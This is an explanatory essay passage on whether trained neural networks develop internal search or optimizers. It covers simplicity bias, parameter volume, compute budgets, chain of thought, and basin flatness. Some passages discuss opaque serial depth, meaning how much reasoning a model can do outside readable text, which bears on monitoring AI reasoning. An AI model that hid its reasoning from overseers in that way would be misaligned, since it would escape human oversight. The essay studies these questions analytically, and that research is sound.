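Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and estimated how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk, which took 645 hours in the slowest run, that flips a few weights at a time and is biased against combinations it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, the size of the bias against each one gives an estimate of how many settings produce it.

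For the smallest of their three networks, the typical setting that fits all the training data compares with gradient descent as follows (percentage of test images correct):

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

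Gradient descent did better in every comparison in the study, by at least 5.4 points. Its lead was large with 30 images and generally shrank as the number of images grew, but for a deeper network on the digits it rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600.

These results are consistent with the close agreement that the 2020 study found at 10,000 images if the trend continues that far, which nobody has checked in networks like these. Volume seems to explain a large part of what training finds, and more of it as the amount of data grows, but gradient descent also seems to have some bias of its own. That bias could make search more or less likely, and measuring volumes won't show which.

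### Small teachers inside large networks

The experiments don't explain why some functions take up so much of the volume of parameter space. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a theorem that gives one mechanism. Suppose a narrow network produced the training labels, and someone draws parameter settings at random for a much wider network until one fits all the labels. The wider network will probably do well on new examples too, with much less training data than its number of parameters would suggest.

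The reason is that a wide network has a great many ways to contain a narrow one. Take a teacher with 10 neurons per layer and a student with 100, so that 10,000 weights connect one student layer to the next. Ten student neurons in each layer can play the part of the teacher. Their incoming weights have to be right, which means 100 weights that copy the teacher's and 900 that are zero, so that the other neurons don't interfere. The remaining 9,000 weights can take any values. If each weight has 16 possible values, the constraint costs 4,000 bits per layer, whereas specifying every weight would cost 40,000. (The same idea of counting free parameters was central to a dispute in 2022 about search itself.)

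A learner needs less data when a larger share of parameter settings compute the teacher's function. If this share is p, it can be expressed in bits as log₂(1/p), and someone drawing settings at random needs about 1/p draws to find one that computes the function. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To make it unlikely that any wrong function drawn along the way fits them all, n has to be around ln(1/p)/ε. For a single layer at 4,000 bits and an error of 10 per cent, that is about 28,000 examples. At 40,000 bits, it would be ten times as many.

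The theorem assumed that weights come from a discrete set and that the labels contain no errors. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed both restrictions for networks of any depth. With continuous weights, the settings that copy the teacher exactly have zero volume, because a weight has no chance of being exactly zero. They therefore had to show that small changes to every weight preserve the teacher's function. The error then scales roughly as wdWD/n, where w and d are the teacher's width and depth, W and D are the student's, and n is the number of examples. If someone has corrupted a limited number of the labels, a random student that fits every label, including the wrong ones, can still be mostly right on other inputs.

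Madhow and Wang describe random selection as the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which nobody could feasibly run. Their result describes what is typical among networks that fit the data and does not cover what gradient descent adds. It is also the most definite answer so far to which kind of simplicity takes up more parameter volume. The bound is better when a smaller network can explain the data, regardless of program length. A teacher network without loops would have to be large to repeat one search step a thousand times, even though the program is short. In this respect, the theorem supports the maze argument less than the phrase "simple functions" suggests.

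### How far the bias depends on the architecture

The 2018 experiment does not rule out that networks generalize for some other reason and that the bias towards simplicity merely accompanies it. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the bias by changing the activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its summed input. Most of the experiments so far used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, the bias hardly depends on how large the random weights are. With tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, larger weights make the network chaotic and weaken the bias.

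They used the seven-input task again, this time with networks of ten layers of 40 neurons. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and had to predict the outputs for the other 64. Networks that started with large weights did significantly worse on simple targets than those that started with small ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner, which chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, did no better than guessing.

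The network with large weights was still strongly biased. By their estimate, it gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a random draw will probably be complex unless the probability of each function halves at the same rate. With small weights, the two effects cancel almost exactly. There are about a thousand times as many functions at 30 bits as at 20, but each is about a thousand times less likely, so a random draw is about equally likely to have either complexity.

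Even in the network with the stronger bias, it isn't quite right that most parameter settings compute simple functions. Any given simple function is vastly more common than any given complex one, but complex functions together account for a sizeable share of the volume. Training data is needed to rule most of them out. Similarly, anyone claiming that a short search routine has a large volume would have to account for how many other functions fit the data equally well.

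Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that nearly all parameter settings of a given architecture produce functions of one characteristic complexity, which is often low. Simplicity is thus common in the architectures people use, but not a law about neural networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions work from 2025 that built networks with specialized activation functions and a bias towards complexity.

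A strong bias towards simplicity can also do harm. The same paper describes a 2026 study of transformers, in which the bias is so extreme that one can construct noisy datasets they fail to learn from. The study used sparse Boolean functions, including parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of certain inputs are 1. A one-line program can compute parity, but changing any one of those inputs changes the output, so by measures based on sensitivity it is as complex as a function of those inputs can be. Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that, for networks with one hidden layer, a fixed parity becomes exponentially harder to learn as the number of inputs involved grows.

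Parity poses a problem for the argument that compression favours search. A short program can compute it by repeating one operation, as a search program does. If parity is hard for networks despite its short description, search may be hard for them for the same reason. A network with loops, or one that writes out intermediate steps, might not have this problem.

### The function and the way a network computes it

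All of these experiments measured properties of functions: how well a truth table compresses, how many inputs lie near a differently labelled one, and how accurate the labels are on new images. Related work studies frequency, meaning how rapidly the output oscillates as the input varies, and finds that networks tend to learn low-frequency patterns before they memorize noise. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical critique of the idea of one objective simplicity bias, points out that every predictor has a simplicity bias relative to some measure of description length. The claim that networks are biased towards simple functions is therefore informative only if the measure is specified.

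Even a perfect preference for short programs would not have produced search in the seven-input network. The network's whole truth table takes up 16 bytes, less than a search routine in any ordinary programming language, so storing the answers would have been the more compressed solution. The 2019 argument applies only to larger tasks, and nobody can count functions by random sampling on those.

A function's volume includes every parameter setting that computes it, regardless of how the network does so. If a chess network that searches and one that relies on learned responses always chose the same moves, the experiments would count them as the same function. Finding out whether search is more common would require dividing that volume between the two algorithms, which none of these studies does.

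## The 2022 objection that search costs too much computation

A network that searches has to do so while it runs, and most networks have a fixed amount of computation for each input. In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov raised this as an objection to the 2019 compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He used "search" in the narrow sense of comparing candidates.

### A fixed budget for each input

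Vendrov thought the compression argument seems natural because of how people write software. A programmer roughly looks for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, since a programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's. Without a limit on running time, that program is usually some kind of explicit search. His extreme example was sorting a list by shuffling it until it is in order.

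Training a network differs in that the architecture fixes the amount of computation in advance, and gradient descent looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within that amount. Vendrov's example allowed 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Using less than the full amount brings no benefit, so training does not favour a search routine for being short. The network could have used the same computation for a better direct policy, one that turns the input into an action without comparing alternatives.

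A network that looks four moves ahead in a game with 30 options at every turn has to evaluate 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. If it evaluates them one after another, it needs at least 810,000 serial steps, but it has only 50. If it evaluates them all at once, Vendrov's budget allows about 6,000 operations and roughly one bit of memory for each position. A modern language model has a much larger budget per step, but it typically has only a few dozen layers, and every further move multiplies the number of positions by 30.

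Search also repeats the same steps, which requires many more weights if the network can't reuse them. Suppose one step uses a million weights and has to run 20 times. A recurrent network can reuse the same million weights each time, but a feedforward network, which passes its input through each layer once, needs 20 copies, or 20 million weights. A transformer applies each layer's weights to every word of its input, but in parallel, so one use can't build on the result of another. *Searching for Search* gives the example of an evaluation function, the part of a search that scores candidates, which a transformer would have to learn again for each use.

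The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* raises this problem as an objection to the 2019 paper. It argues that optimization algorithms are compact in programming languages because those languages have loops, and that they lose this advantage in a network that has to contain a separate copy of each repeated step. It adds that gradient descent can't coordinate the copies, because it adjusts each weight as if all the others were staying the same. The author abandoned the essay after finding a paper in which small transformers seemed to learn a form of gradient descent internally, but later decided that a result about simplified one-layer transformers and very particular problems didn't refute the general argument.

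The coordination problem is less serious if a partly built search is useful, which Hubinger and colleagues had already questioned in 2019. If each repetition improves the answer a little, training can build the first copy and then benefit from adding a second.

Vendrov limited his claim in several ways. It doesn't rule out control, in which a trained network represents outcomes and steers towards them, as a thermostat does in a very simple way. Training might also select for search in domains such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for a direct policy to exploit. And future training methods might favour short descriptions more strongly, for example if limited bandwidth between many computers restricted how much information training could put into a network.

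Vendrov also tentatively concluded that short programs can be harder to predict than large networks of heuristics. One of his examples was the 3n + 1 rule, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. The rule takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 along the way. He suspected that, at a given level of ability, search is more likely than control to go catastrophically wrong in new situations. If so, a network of heuristics learned by gradient descent might be safer than a program built around a simple search.

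### Search that doesn't list every plan

John Wentworth replied on 15 August 2022, in the essay where he defined general-purpose search. He agreed that generating and testing whole plans is inefficient and that training probably won't select for it, but argued that most of the effort in efficient search methods goes into making the problem smaller. One way to do this is problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem.

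In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls. The shortest route is then a straight line to the exit, and its length is a useful heuristic for choosing which directions to explore first. The straight-line distance to Seattle that guides A* comes from ignoring the roads in the same way. Because relaxation works on many kinds of problem, a network could use it to produce heuristics for new tasks instead of storing a separate set for each. johnswentworth adds that heuristics often depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with a full calendar, it helps to look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

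Heuristics can greatly reduce the computation a search needs. If a heuristic picks out three promising moves at each turn of the game above, only 3⁴, or 81, final positions remain. *Searching for Search* suggests asking where a search gets its bits of optimization. Choosing one line of play out of 810,000 takes about 19.6 bits, of which the heuristic supplies 13.3 and comparing the remaining lines supplies 6.3. Vendrov treated search as a matter of degree, and would call such a process less search-like the more of its optimization comes from heuristics. On the broad definition, all of it is search, so the two men disagreed partly about words. The example also answers part of the objection, since 81 positions fit into a fixed computation budget far more easily than 810,000.

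The essay's other argument is that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento, and finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same kind. A routine that accepts any start and destination can solve both problems, while one with Seattle built in as the destination can't help with the first leg. So even a network that only ever has to reach one goal may benefit from a search routine that accepts other goals, because it can use that routine on subproblems.

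A commenter asked whether this process still ends in listing candidates, since something has to solve the smallest subproblems. johnswentworth replied that listing candidates is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in reducing it to that size. For example, a plan with 20 yes-or-no choices has 1,048,576 versions. If the choices split into four independent groups of five, each group has only 32 versions, so there are 128 to check in total.

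Vendrov commented that the essay had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires, and he added the essay to the caveats in his post. He thought the recursion argument was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks. A transformer would need another copy of the routine for each level of recursion, so it would lose the savings that make recursion attractive.

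He still rejected the 2019 compression argument, at least for the machine learning of the time. He thought large networks generalize because gradient descent with weight decay finds policies with a small weight norm, which need not have short descriptions. He also doubted the argument from parameter volume, partly because developers seemed unable to distil GPT-3 into a much smaller model. After this exchange, the best argument for internal search was that good heuristics can make it worth the computation, an argument that doesn't require training to favour short programs.

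### Doing the search during training

Even when a search would take little computation, training can instead produce a network that has already learned the answer. Beren Millidge distinguishes these two kinds of optimization in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out a good response to each new situation when it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimizer learns a map from problems to solutions in advance, then applies it to new problems. In effect, training does the search once and stores the results in the weights.

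The word "amortised" refers to spreading this initial computation over many uses. Suppose searching for an answer takes 10,000 operations. Training a network to give the answer directly takes 50 million, including those needed to collect solved examples, and each use of the trained network takes 10. After just over 5,000 problems, the network has used fewer operations in total than search would have. A widely used model handles far more problems than that, which gives developers a strong reason to prefer amortised optimization.

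Amortised optimization's main weakness is in situations unlike the training examples. A chess program with a tree search needs only the rules and enough computation to play well, whereas a purely amortised player must see millions of games and generalize well from them. One commenter on Wentworth's essay had similarly argued that the world itself favours general-purpose search, because agents often face problems whose solutions they couldn't have memorized. Many systems, such as the chess program Leela, combine the two methods. Millidge thought that highly capable AI would probably be such a hybrid, relying mainly on amortised optimization, though he was very uncertain.

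In these terms, the dispute about internal optimizers is whether amortised training produces a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge thought it could, because solving a problem directly may sometimes be the best way to get the right answer. But he thought the network's fixed number of layers and lack of recurrence or branching would make a powerful direct optimizer hard to build. AlphaZero's network is hard to classify because it is trained to imitate the results of a tree search. Vendrov expected that it doesn't search itself, but wondered whether it might go wrong in similar ways to a system that does.

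*Searching for Search* raises questions that make even a hybrid hard to recognize. A chess player may search over threats instead of moves, so someone looking for a list of candidate moves inside a network could miss a search that is really there. In A*, the goal is a destination that feeds into the distance estimate, but nobody knew what form a goal would take in a search that a network had learned. The essay also notes that transformers seem to arrive at a candidate answer in their early layers and refine it in later ones. It speculates that a network might use rough solutions to discover constraints, and use those constraints to find better solutions. It could equally be using a giant collection of heuristics. (Researchers have since found planning inside some trained networks.)

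### Escaping the budget by writing

All these arguments are about a single forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers once. A language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, then reads that token as part of its input on the next pass. A 50-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can go through 50,000 layers in sequence, using the same weights on each pass. The search step that needed 20 copies then needs only one, as long as the model can write down the result of each repetition. Millidge had already distinguished optimizers that form within one forward pass from those that form across several. He described chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a very basic kind of direct optimization.

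A model that writes out its search has to put its intermediate results into a compact form, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. It also still needs heuristics to limit how many positions it evaluates. At 50 tokens per position, evaluating 81 positions would take about 4,000 tokens, while evaluating 810,000 would take about 40 million.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the idea of a serial budget more exact by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable step and the next. They count simple operations on one or two numbers, so adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two additions can be done in parallel before a final one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits from 4,490 operations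 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. These figures are much larger than the number of layers because each layer involves many operations.

Longer inputs hardly raise the limit. For the largest Gemma 3 model, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to it. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the possible depth grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a result from complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain. They conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. The result covers only the general problem, so a network could still do well on cases where heuristics are enough.

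The budget has not changed much as models have improved. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) found that a similar measure closely follows the number of layers in most open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. A change of architecture could raise it much faster. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a diffusion language model, which repeatedly revises a block of text instead of writing one token at a time. Its upper limit on this measure is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if they can.

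Recurrent networks can also extend the computation without writing out intermediate steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same block of four layers repeatedly. It tracked the probability the model assigned to each option in multiple-choice questions from one pass to the next. The model typically spread its probability over several options, moved towards one, and then either settled on it or switched. It switched in 32 per cent of cases, most often away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and switching improved accuracy. The early phase, when probability was spread over several options, was 54 per cent shorter when the alternatives were obviously wrong.

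This fits Vendrov's view that recurrence makes search more likely. But the questions supplied the candidates, so the model didn't have to generate any. The probabilities could also have changed because the model gradually accumulated evidence for each option, without a separate step that evaluates them.

### Whether reasoning models search in their text

Models do much better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with their reasoning mode on and off. The table gives the percentage they solved of 80 competition mathematics problems and of 100 programming problems.

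| Model | Mathematics, off | Mathematics, on | Programming, off | Programming, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 58 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 52 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 97.5 | 47 | 90 |

Work from 2025 showed that models may still reason in their visible answers when reasoning mode is off. The figures with reasoning off therefore don't measure what a model can do in one forward pass, and the benefit of writing could be larger than the table suggests. The gains also don't show that the models search, since writing out a long multiplication improves accuracy without any comparison of alternatives.

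The structure of the text is better evidence. Luo and colleagues sorted the models' reasoning into activities such as planning, exploring and verifying, and arranged the steps as trees, with a new branch for each different approach. The companies hide these models' reasoning, so the researchers used a substitute they had checked against open models. Most of the models often dropped one approach and started another. This is search in a fairly ordinary sense, although a model that tries one approach at a time until something works doesn't necessarily compare several and choose the best.

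Counts of backtracking need similar care. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts any point where the text abandons or corrects an earlier idea, calculation or approach and adopts a new one. This covers both giving up on a whole plan and fixing an arithmetic error.

GPT-6 Astra solved 97.5 per cent of the mathematics problems and wrote the shortest reasoning text. It went almost directly to the answer, with little trial and error, and often skipped elementary steps that other models wrote out. When Luo and colleagues gave this text to weaker models, some failed to produce an answer that the text already contained, while stronger models could use it almost without loss.

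Astra may have amortised more of the work, so that it recognises a good approach without trying bad ones. Or it may compare approaches within its forward passes and write down only the one it chooses. The text alone isn't enough to tell which is happening. Vendrov remarked in 2022 that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action, and would be the same as perfect control. If more capable models keep moving in this direction, visible search may become less common.

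Another study, *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), tested search more directly by removing the parts that depend on knowledge. In its task, a model explores a hidden tree with rewards at the ends of some branches. At each turn, the model sees the branches leading from its current position and a noisy estimate of that position's value, then chooses where to go next. Kim and colleagues proved that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out several standard search methods in this setting. A longer search doesn't require more layers because the transformer makes only one choice per turn and can read the history of the search in its input. They also trained small transformers from scratch to imitate these methods.

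Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, did much worse. On trees with six levels of two-way branching, 64 ends and 8 rewards, it did about as well as choosing unexplored branches at random, and its reasoning mode did worse than that. Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The model improved after further training on examples of search, which suggests that the architecture wasn't the main obstacle and that its original training had given it little general skill at search.

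## The 2022 dispute over free parameters and volume

The August 2022 essay in which johnswentworth defined general-purpose search also contains a version of the compression argument based on counting parameters. If a policy requires particular values for only some of a network's parameters, the others are free to vary. The more free parameters there are, the more settings implement the policy, and the more likely training is to find one. He called this the main argument for why networks with a large surplus of parameters can generalize at all.

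A network trained on varied problems needs general abilities, and a few general components should take fewer parameters than many specialized ones. So training should favour general-purpose heuristics, general methods for producing heuristics, and general-purpose search, as long as the architecture can express them and the environment varies enough.

### Small weights

Ivan Vendrov accepted other parts of the essay but rejected this one in the comments. He thought networks generalize through weight decay, which selects for small weights rather than short programs. As evidence, he cited an interpretability study by Neel Nanda in which weight decay slowly moved a network from memorized answers to a general algorithm.

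A network with a low norm does not necessarily use few parameters either, since spreading a value over several weights lowers the norm. The two kinds of simplicity are more closely linked in a transformer's attention layers, where some pairs of weight matrices affect the output only through their product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that weight decay on the two factors comes to penalize the sum of the product's singular values, which are the amounts by which the product stretches its input along different axes. This penalty tends to make many of those amounts zero, which gives the product a low rank. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but 19,900 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 10.

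*Inductive biases stick around* points out that double descent happens without any explicit penalty, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation of generalization. It attributes the inductive bias to the architecture and stochastic gradient descent. Vendrov's point about norms could still hold, since gradient descent can favour small weights in some models even without a penalty on large ones.

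Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, suspected that a low norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said that this would change his mind if it were true. Bushnaq proposed that a penalty on weights discourages a network from passing information between its parts, which leaves it with fewer independent features and lets its parameters vary more without raising the loss. He recalled that his group's experiments with "connection costs" had suggested this, but he wasn't sure he had seen anyone use the L2 norm as the cost. The resulting measure of complexity seemed to him related to Kolmogorov complexity, but he wasn't sure they were the same.

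### A matrix with no shorter description

In the comments on his own essay, Vendrov had already argued at length with Vladimir Nesov about volume. Nesov's defence was to group parameter settings by the shortest description of what they do. He thought groups with shorter descriptions contain more settings. Gradient descent doesn't use the descriptions, but it starts at a random point and selects for behaviour, so it tends to end up in a large group.

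Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, would be. Nesov answered that he meant relatively short, which "could be 500 gigabytes". That is little or no compression, since GPT-3's parameters take 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and 700 at four. He claimed that a model still more or less memorizes its training data, but that each additional detail in its behaviour makes training less likely to select that model.

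Vendrov's counterexample was a model consisting of a single square matrix of parameters. In general, the shortest description of what such a model does is the matrix itself. By a standard counting argument, fewer than one setting in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than writing out all the entries. Vendrov granted that some simpler behaviours, those of non-invertible matrices, might each take up more volume than any one invertible matrix. But a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so he considered the pressure towards short descriptions infinitesimal.

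Nesov had himself said that his claim fails if every setting counts as a separate behaviour and descriptions have to be exact. It can hold when nearly identical behaviours count as the same and the network has layers. For example, if a model multiplies its input by one weight, drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the weight falls within 0.01 of zero in 1 per cent of draws, and within 0.01 of one half equally often. If the model multiplies its input by two such weights in succession, their product falls within 0.01 of zero in 5.6 per cent of draws, because one small weight is enough, but within 0.01 of one half in only 0.7 per cent. The second layer makes "always output zero" about eight times as common as "output half the input". Vendrov's matrix therefore shows that volume does not favour simplicity in every model, but it is little evidence about networks with many layers.

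### How far GPT-3 should shrink

In the comments on johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov also suggested that if the volume argument were right, developers should be able to distil GPT-3 into a model with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, or between 1.75 and 17.5 billion. He said that in practice they managed a reduction of perhaps a factor of two before performance dropped dramatically, so most of the parameters must be essential to the policy. He cited no measurements for this.

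Bushnaq replied by asking why anyone should expect a factor of ten. If half the directions in parameter space were completely flat, that would already be a lot.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 8 bits each. Policy A fixes the values of 500 weights and policy B fixes 510, and the rest can take any value. A's 500 free weights have 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible settings and B's 490 have 2³⁹²⁰, so A fills 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) times the volume of B. But removing all the free weights shrinks the network by a factor of 2 under A and 1.96 under B. Volume can therefore overwhelmingly favour one policy even when neither makes the network very compressible, so Vendrov's factor of two doesn't count against the argument.

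The same holds if the search is only a small part of the model. Suppose GPT-3 used 80 billion parameters to store knowledge and could choose its outputs with either a planning routine of 10 million parameters or heuristics of 1 billion. The whole model would shrink by a factor of 2.19 with the routine and 2.16 with the heuristics. Nobody could tell from those figures which one it contained, although the difference of 990 million parameters would have a very large effect on volume.

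The comparison of A with B leaves out how many policies of each kind there are. This could matter for search, because many different bundles of heuristics may do well in training. Ten extra 8-bit weights can take 2⁸⁰ combinations of values. If every combination gave a different bundle that fit the training data, the bundles together would fill as much volume as A, and A would lose its advantage.

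### Flat directions and removable weights

Bushnaq also replied that free directions in parameter space may not line up with individual parameters, so a network with p free directions might not have p weights that one could discard.

If a model outputs w₁ + w₂ when the right answer is 1, and its loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², then any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. The loss is therefore flat in one direction, along which w₁ rises by as much as w₂ falls. But deleting w₁ from the solution (½, ½) without changing w₂ raises the loss from 0 to 0.25, and w₂ has to be retuned to 1 to bring it back to 0. Pruning could therefore reveal this freedom only if the model is retrained afterwards.

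In some cases retuning doesn't help either. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero along a whole curve, which includes the points (1, 1) and (2, ½). The weights can move along this curve without changing the loss, so there is one free direction at each point. But setting either weight to zero makes the loss 1, whatever the other weight is. The model still needs only one stored number, since one could fix w₁ at 1 and adjust only w₂. So the number of weights that pruning can set to zero may be lower than the number of free directions, even in a model with considerable redundancy in its parameters.

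### Where flat directions come from

In May 2022, Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* tried to work out what makes a solution flat. *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, by CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, took up the same question that August. A "basin" here is the region around a solution where the loss stays low.

Take a network with N parameters and k training examples. For simplicity, let its output be a single number, fᵢ on the i-th example, where the right answer is yᵢ. With squared error, the loss is

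L = Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Differentiating once with respect to a parameter θₐ gives 2 Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ) ∂fᵢ/∂θₐ. Differentiating again, with respect to a parameter θ_b, gives

∂²L/∂θₐ∂θ_b = 2 Σᵢ (∂fᵢ/∂θₐ)(∂fᵢ/∂θ_b) + 2 Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ) ∂²fᵢ/∂θₐ∂θ_b

If the network fits its data perfectly, every fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so the second sum disappears. The matrix of these second derivatives is the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves in every direction.

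Now let gᵢ be the list of slopes of the i-th output, one for each parameter. Hebbar calls this the behavioral gradient. After a small step v from the solution, the loss is approximately

Σᵢ (gᵢ · v)²

because gᵢ · v is roughly how much the i-th output changes. This sum is zero only if v is perpendicular to every one of the gradients. If r of the gradients are linearly independent (meaning that none of those r is a weighted sum of the others), there are N − r independent directions without curvature. With 1,000 parameters and 100 examples there are at least 900. If only 60 of the 100 gradients are independent, there are 940.

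CallumMcDougall and colleagues use the example f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose gradient with respect to the parameters is (1, x, cos x). They treat each entry as a feature of the network. If the training inputs are 0, 2π and 4π, the cosine is 1 at all three, so that feature is indistinguishable from the constant. The gradients are (1, 0, 1), (1, 2π, 1) and (1, 4π, 1), and the last equals twice the middle one minus the first. Only two are independent, which leaves one flat direction, in which raising θ₀ by some amount t and lowering θ₂ by t doesn't change the outputs on the training inputs.

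Moving in that direction does not change the outputs on the training inputs, but it raises the output at x = π by 2t. The parameter settings along it therefore implement different policies that agree on the training data. So the flatness of a solution measures how many nearby settings fit the data. Wentworth's argument depends on how many settings implement one particular policy, which could be a much smaller number.

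The size of the features matters as well as their number. If a feature's values are ten times smaller throughout the training data, its contribution to the curvature is a hundred times smaller. CallumMcDougall and colleagues concluded that a solution is broad if it has few independent features and those features are small, at least near the solution, where the quadratic approximation holds.

Hebbar looked for the cause of dependent gradients in the information a network discards. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the network has lost the information that distinguished them, and their gradients can differ only for the parameters before that layer. If 100 inputs become indistinguishable in this way and only 50 parameters come before the layer, at most 51 of the 100 gradients can be independent.

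This gives the volume argument a mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't clearly favour search. Hebbar at first thought that simple circuits caused flat basins directly, then that they did so through information loss, and finally that circuit complexity predicted much less than expected. The relationship with Kolmogorov complexity was unknown. A network that compares candidates may have to keep details of its input until it has evaluated the candidates, whereas a heuristic can discard most of those details immediately. If so, information loss would favour the heuristic.

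### Whether training finds the flattest solutions

In Hebbar's experiments on networks with about 20 parameters, trained on four data points, neither circuit complexity nor the number of flat directions predicted very well which solution training would find.

*Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022), which came out of an eight-day project under Wentworth, tested the prediction on networks of several widths. The task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and therefore has only four data points. The project trained each network 150 times from random starting points and counted the Hessian's near-zero eigenvalues at the end. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along the Hessian's principal directions, so a near-zero eigenvalue marks a nearly flat direction. If broader basins attract more starting points, most runs should end with the largest possible number of flat directions.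 Instead, the most common result was slightly below the maximum, and wider networks reached the maximum less often.

One possible explanation is that there are many more of the slightly narrower basins, which is the same problem as there being many policies like B. A commenter suggested another explanation, that a network may be less likely to fall into a narrow hole with vertical walls than into a wide funnel, even if the funnel's lowest part is a single point. The number of flat directions describes only the floor of the hole, and the steepness of the other directions matters too.

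These networks are tiny, so the results may not carry over to large ones. Still, the prediction from the volume argument was wrong in about the simplest setting where anyone could check it.

The project also distinguished two meanings of compression. One is the length of the program that computes a particular function. The other is vagueness, where specifying a good enough function takes fewer bits because any of a large set will do. Flat directions measure vagueness. One can convert vagueness into a description length with a code that gives short names to large regions of parameter space, but the project called this argument "kind of vacuous" because choosing that code already assumes the network's bias. Reaching Wentworth's conclusion would require showing that the code also gives short names to short programs.

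### The case against basin breadth

Spencer Becker-Kahn, who like Hebbar was being mentored by Evan Hubinger, thought the mathematics was too general to reveal much about neural networks. In the comments on Hebbar's essay, he pointed out that the calculations use only simple, well-established facts about smooth functions. He would be surprised if they led to a substantial result about deep learning without some use of the layers, the random starting point or gradient descent. He also worried that "information loss" might just be another way of saying that the gradients are dependent, and so couldn't explain that dependence.

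In a comment on the August essay, he asked what "feature" meant, apart from an entry in the gradient. Bushnaq replied that he used the word as interpretability researchers do, for a function from the input to the activation of some neurons or a combination of them. He accepted that the calculation was only a hint that this was the right way to measure independence.

Becker-Kahn also noted that the results assume more parameters than training outputs, while the reverse is common in practice. When the gradients are dependent, it is hard to conclude anything about the shape of the set of solutions. For example, if a model's output is w² and the right answer is 0, the loss is w⁴, which has no curvature at w = 0 even though that is the only solution. Hebbar later agreed that the essay hadn't held up well.

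There is evidence that the loss is nearly flat across large parts of the parameter space around real solutions. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found that the Hessian's eigenvalues form a bulk around zero, with outliers far from it. They attributed the bulk to the network having more parameters than it needs, and the outliers to the data. But they saw this pattern before and after training, so many small eigenvalues don't by themselves show that training has found a simple solution.

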